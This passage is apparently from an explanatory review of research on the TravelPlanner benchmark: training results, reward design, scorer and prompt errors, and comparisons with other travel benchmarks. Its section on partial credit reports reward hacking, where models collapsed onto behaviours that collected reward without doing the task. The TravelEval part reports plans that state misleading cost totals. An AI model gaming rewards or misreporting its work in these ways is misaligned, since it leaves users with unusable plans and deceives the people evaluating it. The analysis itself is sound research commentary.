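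Wu and colleagues, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and two other institutions, trained the older Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used a program to create more than 10,000 new requests and check that each had a solution. They first trained the models to imitate 1,198 successful runs by DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking, then used reinforcement learning on 1,000 other requests.

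The table shows final pass rates in percent on the test set in two-stage mode. The curriculum in the last row starts training with the dense reward and moves in steps to the all-or-nothing reward. Zhu and colleagues averaged their results over five runs of 500 training steps each.

| Reward | Zhu and colleagues, 8B | Zhu and colleagues, 32B | Wu and colleagues, 1.5B | Wu and colleagues, 3B | Wu and colleagues, 7B |
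|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.6 | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| Dense | 39.9 | 42.3 | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| Whole categories | 13.3 | 44.1 | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 44.3 | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| Curriculum | 27.1 | 47.0 | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 |

Before training, the 8B model delivered no usable plans on the test set. With the all-or-nothing reward, it collapsed in all five runs and ended with no passes. The 32B model started with a few successes, which were enough for it to learn from any of the four rewards.

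Zhu and colleagues then trained for longer with the dense reward. The 32B model reached 56.9% after 2,000 steps and the 8B model reached 56.4% after 3,000, a negligible difference. The 8B model needed about 3.5 times less computation to come within a tenth of the larger model's best score.

After being trained to imitate a teacher model, Wu and colleagues' 7B model scored 19.7%, close to the teacher's 21.1% on the validation set. Reinforcement learning then raised the 7B model's score to 62.8%, the best result in either study and almost three times GPT-5's score.

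They argue that feedback on the final outcome alone is insufficient because the all-or-nothing reward was not the best at any model size. Their figures support this only weakly. That reward finished within 3.3 points of the best one at every size, probably because imitation had already made successes common enough to learn from. At a pass rate of 6.9%, where their smallest model started, up to 44% of groups contain a success. Partial credit seems to matter most for a model that starts with no successes.

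### Size, data and training method

Wu and colleagues also recommend the curriculum for their two smaller models and the dense reward for the 7B model. The paper gives one score for each combination, so it is hard to know whether the ranking would repeat. At 1.5 billion parameters, the curriculum led the all-or-nothing reward by 1.1 points. By comparison, the 95% confidence intervals for five runs of the 32B model in *Planner-R1* extended 7 to 14 points on either side of the average.

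Model size had a much clearer effect between 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, where the score with the dense reward nearly doubled. In *Planner-R1*, the 8B and 32B models finished level, so a larger model is not always better. The 7B model beat both, but it also had successful runs to imitate, more training requests and a more helpful prompt, so it is unclear from this comparison which of these helped most.

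Wu and colleagues trained the 3B model with the curriculum on different numbers of requests. It passed 37.5% of the test tasks after training on 100 requests, 49.9% after 1,000 and 50.8% after 2,000. The second thousand added little and lowered the model's average score from 35.0% to 32.2% on seven sets of factual questions, which it answered by searching Wikipedia.

The difficulty of the requests mattered more. They compared four sets of 1,000:

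| Training requests | All commonsense constraints met (%) | Final pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 79.7 | 45.3 |
| Medium only | 69.2 | 41.1 |
| Hard only | 48.4 | 25.9 |
| Mixed, four easy to three medium and three hard | 83.0 | 49.9 |

Training only on hard requests gave the worst result, even for the commonsense rules, which are the same at every level. A small model rarely produces a successful plan for a hard request, so rewards are sparse again. Easy requests give the model enough successes to learn the basic rules but little practice with room and cuisine requirements.

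The more elaborate training methods DAPO and ARPO helped only the smallest model. DAPO discards groups in which every attempt earns the same reward, because the model can't learn from them. ARPO starts extra attempts from points where the model's next step is uncertain.

| Method | 1.5B (%) | 3B (%) | 7B (%) | GPU hours for 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.1 | 48.2 | 62.8 | 368 |
| DAPO | 36.9 | 45.6 | 58.4 | 390 |
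| ARPO | 37.5 | 47.5 | 58.3 | 547 |

This again fits the sparse-reward explanation, because extra exploration is most useful when successes are rare. In the last test, search tools failed at random during training. The 3B model learned almost as well as before at failure rates of up to 5%, but its score clearly fell at 10%.

### What the models learned

The trained models beat GPT-5 mainly by learning the benchmark's unstated rules. After training, the 7B model met all eight commonsense constraints on 87.4% of the test tasks, compared with 23.4% for GPT-5. It was still slightly behind on the hard constraints, which the requests state, at 66.5% compared with 71.1%. Training gave the 7B model feedback thousands of times on which plans the scorer accepts, and GPT-5 had no such feedback.

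Results on other benchmarks also suggest that much of the gain is specific to TravelPlanner. Zhu and colleagues tested their models on NATURAL PLAN without further training. On its trip-planning tasks, the 8B model went from 12.9% before training to 14.0% after 2,000 steps, then fell to 10.7% after 3,000. Over the same 3,000 steps, its TravelPlanner score rose from zero to 56.4%. The 32B model's gains carried over more. It improved from 11.3% to 19.5% on NATURAL PLAN trips and from 28.0% to 33.9% on τ-bench, a test of customer-service tasks.

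Wu and colleagues also found that the 7B model with the best TravelPlanner score fell from 41.9% to 36.7% on the factual questions, lower than its score after imitation training. The model trained with the reward for whole categories scored 3.9 points lower on TravelPlanner but reached 42.9% on the factual questions.

The best trained models still lacked the backtracking that Xie and colleagues had called for in 2024. In one failed run, a model from Wu and colleagues planned five days in Michigan for two people who wanted private rooms that allowed parties. It chose a city, found that no room there met both demands, and booked an unsuitable room instead of trying another city. In a successful run, a model found no driving route from St. Petersburg to Appleton, Wisconsin, and switched to flights. The models could replace a single step that didn't work but had trouble reversing an early decision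 that affected the rest of the plan.

### Using written feedback during training

A reward is a single number, so it doesn't identify the fault in a plan. *FBOS-RL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds written feedback to training, much as LLM-Modulo adds it to planning. For each request, the model writes *n* drafts, and a rule-based program scores each one and describes its faults. For each draft, the model then reads the request, the draft and the feedback, and writes *k* new versions. Four drafts with three new versions each, for example, would give the model 16 attempts to learn from.

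The difficulty is that the finished model will have to plan without this feedback. The method therefore trains it to produce the improved plans when it sees only the original request *q*. For each piece of text *a*ₜ in an improved plan, it compares two probabilities:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid \tilde q, a_{<t})}$$

Here *q̃* is the longer prompt that includes the faulty draft and the feedback. The denominator is the probability of the text under the model that wrote it with this help, and the numerator is its probability under the model in training, without the help. The ratio corrects for the difference between the two prompts. A second training objective rewards the model for using feedback well, so that later rounds produce better plans to learn from.

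Zhang and colleagues compared this with ordinary GRPO on the TravelPlanner validation set, using the same number of attempts for both. The best final pass rate during training was higher by a relative 7.91% with Llama-3.1-8B and 5.93% with Qwen3-14B. On a score of 50%, those gains would be about four and three percentage points. GRPO needed 1.52 and 2.13 times as many attempts to reach its best score as the new method needed to match it. The faster learning is the more impressive result, because picking each run's best score on the same tasks used to measure success tends to inflate the best scores of both methods.

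### When partial credit rewards the wrong behaviour

Partial credit carries a risk called reward hacking, in which a model learns to collect reward without doing the task. The greedy search program from TravelPlanner's launch passed no tasks, but its micro and macro pass rates would earn it an average dense reward of about

$$0.720 + 0.524 + 0 + 0.318 + 0 \approx 1.6$$

points per plan. By the same calculation, GPT-4-Turbo with the data supplied would average about 1.7, although it passed 44 of the 1,000 test tasks.

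In February 2026, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues at ServiceNow and several institutions in Montreal ran into this problem in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*. They trained small models with help from a stronger one, DeepSeek V3.1. During training, the small model could see hints based on DeepSeek's successful runs, such as which search tools DeepSeek had called, and it had to learn to do the task without them.

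At first, they used the scoring order in the official code, which checks the easy constraints before the hard ones. They found that the models "collapse onto undesired behaviors". In a collapse, a model tends to give similar responses to every request because they reliably earn some credit. The scoring order probably encouraged this, since a plan could earn the early points without progress on the traveller's demands, and progress on those demands earned nothing until the plan passed the earlier checks.

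Penaloza and colleagues changed the scoring so that each easy check counts together with its related hard one. For example, the program checks dietary requirements immediately after the agent books a restaurant, so a booking that ignores the traveller's wishes no longer earns the same credit. They had a similar problem with τ-bench and removed a tool for transferring customers to a human because it kept leading to reward hacking.

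The final pass rate doesn't have this weakness because it gives no partial credit. Changing how partial credit builds up affects what a model learns but not the benchmark's standard for a pass.

Penaloza and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B rose from 23.6% to 44.1% on the 180 validation tasks and that DeepSeek V3.1 scored 45.0%. These are probably not final pass rates, so they may not be comparable with results that are. Zhu and colleagues measured a final pass rate of zero for the untrained Qwen3-8B, and Wu and colleagues measured 21.1% for a newer DeepSeek model on the validation set. Differences in prompts and settings may explain part of the gap, but partial credit would explain it more easily.

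## Whether a plan that passes is a good plan

TravelPlanner's scorer can reject a plan only for breaking one of thirteen constraints. Xie and colleagues describe the final pass rate as an indicator of how well agents produce "plans that meet a practical standard". By that description, the several systems that passed more than nine in ten tasks by 2025 would be fit to plan real trips. But one plan that Hao and colleagues print in full, from the solver-based system, shows how much the constraints leave out.

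### Five days away, 35 hours in taxis

Three people want to travel from Atlanta to two cities in Minnesota from 3 to 7 March 2022, on a budget of $7,900. They don't want to drive themselves, and they would like entire rooms where they can hold parties. The system returned this plan:

| Day | Taxi ride | Sights and meals | Night in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Atlanta to Minneapolis, 16 h 26 min, $1,821 | Minneapolis Sculpture Garden, dinner | Minneapolis |
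| 2 | Minneapolis to St. Cloud, 1 h 6 min, $105 | Blacklight Adventures, three meals in St. Cloud | St. Cloud |
| 3 | None | A trampoline park, three meals | St. Cloud |
| 4 | None | Beaver Island Trail, three meals | St. Cloud |
| 5 | St. Cloud to Atlanta, 17 h 19 min, $1,919 | Breakfast and lunch in St. Cloud | None |

Judging by what is printed, the plan breaks none of the benchmark's rules. Its twelve restaurants and four attractions are all different and all in the right cities. The route starts and ends in Atlanta, and the party travels only by taxi, so there is no conflict between means of transport. The rides cost $3,845, which leaves $4,055 for rooms and meals.

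The travellers could not follow the plan, though. If they left Atlanta at 06:00 and travelled without stopping, they would reach Minneapolis at 21:26 local time, with the sculpture garden and dinner still to come. To be at the garden by 18:00, they would have to leave home by 02:34.

The last day is impossible because the plan has the party eating lunch in St. Cloud, but they would have to leave by 05:41 to get home before midnight. If they left after lunch, at 13:00, they would arrive in Atlanta at 07:19 on 8 March, the day after the trip should end.

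The timing of the meals on all three travel days suggests that a program started each taxi ride at midnight and placed meals in the departure city until the ride was over. On day 2, the party would reach St. Cloud at 01:06, so all three meals are there. On day 5, it would reach Atlanta at 17:19, so breakfast and lunch are in St. Cloud, even though the taxi would have left about twelve hours before lunch. The official scorer doesn't catch this because it checks only that each meal is in one of the day's cities.

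The taxis also take up almost half the budget, and the scorer doesn't check whether a plan is good value. Atlanta and Minneapolis both have major airports, so the database probably includes flights between them. The cities are about 900 miles apart by air. If the benchmark's price formula uses miles, as US flight records do, three tickets would cost roughly $540 to $1,360, compared with $1,821 for the taxi.

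Plans from other planners have similar flaws. The student's plan for the Colorado party begins with a drive of more than 19 hours, and Mind Evolution's accepted trip to Albany includes a statue visit on the day the flight home leaves at 05:05. The solver could easily avoid such plans with one more constraint, such as an eight-hour limit on any journey. Hao and colleagues had already shown that their system could handle new demands such as non-stop flights, but a limit on travel time would not have raised its TravelPlanner score.

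### Rules the data could support

Some of the missing rules would need no new data. The sandbox contains departure and arrival times for flights and durations for drives, so a program could check whether a day has enough hours for everything in it. The room listings include a review rating, but no constraint uses it, so a plan with the worst-rated room in the city scores the same as one with the best if both fit the budget.

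Other rules would need a different database. For each attraction, Xie and colleagues kept the name, address, phone number, website and coordinates, but not the opening hours. The restaurants and rooms were placed in cities at random and have no real location there, so a program can't check whether the hotel is near the sights or how far the traveller must go for dinner.

*TravelEval* (2026) introduces a travel benchmark with 26 measures, partly to fill such gaps. It argues that earlier benchmarks pay too much attention to constraints and too little to a plan's time and distance. It also criticises them for judging each day separately, which hides how the choice of accommodation and the pace of visits affect the whole trip. The Atlanta plan supports much of this criticism, since its middle days look reasonable and the problem is how the travellers get there and back.

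### Errors in the prompts, prices and code

Xie and colleagues reviewed every request and student plan and corrected the errors they found. Their paper still contains faults that could affect scores.

The sample itinerary in the standard prompt, which repeats a restaurant, also doesn't match the request above it. The request is for a week-long trip from Roanoke to Illinois for seven people, without flying. The itinerary is a three-day trip from Ithaca to Charlotte, with flights both ways. It is meant to show the format, but a model that treats it as a correct answer could learn that the cities, the length of the trip and the ban on flying don't matter.

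In sole-planning mode, the prompt for ReAct and Reflexion introduces the cost calculator as "CostEnquiry" but then tells the agent to call "CostEuquiry". If the experiments used this wording and the program accepted only the correct name, an agent that copied the misspelling would have wasted a step. This may be one reason these two strategies delivered fewer plans than direct prompting. Xie and colleagues instead blame a mismatch between the agents' reasoning and their actions. Either fault in the prompts would tend to lower the launch scores, but its effect is unknown.

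The paper's taxi price also doesn't match the data. Its appendix lists taxis at 0.15 times the distance and self-driving at 1 times the distance, but taxis in the Atlanta plan cost exactly $1 per kilometre. At the appendix's rate, the three rides would cost $577 instead of $3,845, a difference of about 41% of the party's budget. A budget checker written from the paper instead of the code would accept many plans that the official scorer rejects.

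The scoring code has also changed. The file history of osunlp's *TravelPlannerLeaderboard*, where researchers upload plans for scoring, lists updates to the hard-constraint script and the main evaluation script about three months after the first upload, but no reasons for them. The updates may not have changed any verdicts, but a small difference between an early score and a later one could come from the scorer instead of the planner.

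### High scores on a different travel test

A system could score well on TravelPlanner by exploiting peculiarities of its artificial data. Researchers can test for this by running the same system on another benchmark. Chen, Suleiman and Chen ran *TriFlow* on *TripTailor*, a 2025 benchmark with more than 500,000 real places and nearly 4,000 itineraries. Its rules cover feasibility, such as using only places in the database, and rationality, such as keeping to the budget.

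TriFlow ran on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-4o it used for TravelPlanner. The table gives the percentage of plans that met all the rules of each kind, with two baselines from TripTailor.

| System | All feasibility rules | All rationality rules | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 96.6 | 22.6 | 21.5 |
| TripTailor's own workflow | 97.3 | 63.7 | 63.3 |
| TriFlow | 99.1 | 97.7 | 97.7 |

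TriFlow's success therefore doesn't depend on invented restaurants or misplaced Brooklyn rooms. It scored higher than the 91.1% it reached on TravelPlanner. The gain over direct prompting came almost entirely from the rationality rules, because even a single prompt usually produced a feasible plan.

But the two benchmarks have similar rules. TripTailor also checks for invented entries, missing information, repeated restaurants and attractions, and overspending, so a system with validators for these faults should do well on both. The result is good evidence that TriFlow's design works with real data, but weaker evidence that it could handle requirements its developers hadn't prepared for. Systems that combined a language model with symbolic programs had failed on most of ChinaTravel's requests from real people.

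TripTailor also compares plans with real itineraries. By that standard, fewer than 10% of the plans from the leading language models reached human level. Those models were not running inside TriFlow, so the figure can't be compared directly with TriFlow's 97.7%. *TriFlow* reports only the rule-based scores, which leaves open whether its plans are as good as the human ones.

### Rules and a judge on the same plans

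*Behavior2Trip* (Cheng, Shan and colleagues, 2026) scored each system by a final pass rate like TravelPlanner's and by the share of plans that a language model accepted when judging them more flexibly.

The benchmark has 11,400 tasks, of which 2,400 are for testing, and uses real places in 24 Chinese cities. The request doesn't state the traveller's preferences, so the planner has to infer them from a history of places the traveller viewed, saved and booked, averaging 39.8 actions. A language model generated these histories by simulating travellers with known preferences. The benchmark has 32 constraints on matters such as accuracy, feasibility, completeness and personal taste.

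Cheng and colleagues tested ordinary models with ReAct, a version of Qwen3-14B trained to imitate successful runs, and another version trained by reinforcement learning, called B2T-Agent. The table gives percentages for the 800 hardest test tasks.

| System | Valid format | Single commonsense constraints met | Final pass rate | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 33.5 | 0.5 | 28.2 |
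| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.0 | 34.1 | 0.5 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.4 | 32.4 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, imitation | 61.5 | 55.2 | 0.3 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, B2T-Agent | 97.4 | 59.4 | 5.0 | 74.3 |

B2T-Agent, the best system, passed about 40 of the 800 tasks under the rules, but the judge accepted 74.3% of its plans. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gap to the judge's tolerance for variations in the output. Some tolerance is reasonable, because a plan missing one breakfast counts as a complete failure in the final pass rate. But B2T-Agent met only 59.4% of the individual commonsense constraints, so either many of those constraints matter little to travellers or the judge was too lenient. The main text does not settle which, because it does not compare the judge's decisions with those of human travellers.

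B2T-Agent ranks first on both scores, but the two scores rank some of the other systems differently. The judge rated Qwen3-32B above GPT-4.1, although Qwen3-32B passed no hard tasks and produced a valid format on less than a third of them. The judge's acceptance rate for Qwen3-32B is higher than the share of its plans in a valid format, so the judge either accepted some malformed plans or judged only the validly formatted ones.

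The rule-based results also contain errors. On the medium tasks, the paper reports a final pass rate of 7.0% for GPT-4.1, although only 3.0% of its plans met all the commonsense constraints. A plan can't pass without meeting them, so the true rate is at most 3.0%. The error puts GPT-4.1 ahead of B2T-Agent, which scored 6.2% on those tasks.

Cheng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B in the same way on Behavior2Trip and tested it on TravelPlanner. It passed 9.0% of the tasks, while GPT-4.1 passed 1.5%. The trained model's main advantage was on the commonsense rules. It met all of them on 25.0% of tasks, compared with 5.7% for GPT-4.1. Training on one travel test therefore seems to help with another. However, Zhu and colleagues had reached 56.4% with the same base model by training it on TravelPlanner itself. The difference fits the view that much of a high score comes from learning this benchmark's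 particular rules, although the two studies also used different tools and training methods.

### Asking travel professionals

*TripScore* also includes constraints on softer qualities and personal preferences, and its researchers had travel professionals compare plans. Three language models wrote plans for 3,000 requests, and the researchers discarded those that broke the format or commonsense rules. They gave the remaining 1,468 pairs of plans to 203 professional trip designers, who ranked plans for destinations they knew and explained their choices. A final pass rate gives both plans in a pair the same credit for common sense, so it can't capture the differences the designers ranked.

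Human rankings are expensive, so other researchers use a language model as the judge. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) calls the rule-based rewards of earlier work unreliable for its tasks, because they include conversations and many kinds of travel questions. One model scores the assistant's work, and another rates that score from 1 to 5 to correct for generous marking. A penalty for faulty tool calls lowers the result further. *TREK* objects that this scheme has no reference answer known to be optimal, and that it penalises malformed tool calls but not needless ones.

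A confident summary can also mislead a judge. In one example from *TravelEval*, a Gemini model's plan gave its total cost as 2,930 yuan, just within the traveller's budget of 3,000. The listed items added up to 5,420 yuan, and the flights alone cost 4,000. In another, GPT-4o's plan left out days 4 to 6 of a seven-day trip but gave a total cost of 4,200 yuan, exactly the budget. Simple programs catch both faults every time, but a reader who trusts the totals may miss them.

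### The case for fixed rules

This reliability is the best argument for TravelPlanner's approach. A program that checks a structured plan against a fixed database gives the same result today as it did in 2024, if nobody has changed the code. Researchers who use the same tasks and mode can compare their results without asking which judge they used. GPT-4-Turbo is less predictable when it copies a plan into the structured format, but a system can avoid that step by writing in the format directly.

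The rules also allow different answers, and Chen and colleagues point out that the students' plans are only a few of many feasible ones. The developers have released student plans only for the 45 training requests, so a model can't memorise the answers to the rest.

Because the students found a valid plan for every request, a failure always means that the system missed something. Hao and colleagues report that their solver hit its 30-minute limit on 1.3% of the 1,180 validation and test requests, or about 15. Without the student plans, nobody could tell whether the solver needed more time or those requests had no solution. But with no impossible requests, the benchmark can't test whether a planner recognises one. *TREK* counts this as a gap, along with the lack of implicit preferences and of any measure of efficient tool use.

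Xie and colleagues never claimed that their eight commonsense rules were complete and invited others to discuss and extend them. Later researchers have mostly kept the protocol as it was. Nimasha and colleagues, for example, adopt its eight commonsense dimensions and its micro, macro and final pass rates.

Extending the rules would also require checking that every request still has a solution. A limit of twelve hours on a day's travel would exclude the taxi rides to and from Minnesota, but it would also exclude the student's plan for the Colorado party. That request would then have no known solution, and its budget would still be close to the cost of the rejected plan. Other requests would probably have the same problem. The developers could run a solver on all 1,225 requests under the new limit, then raise the budget or change the dates wherever it found no valid plan.
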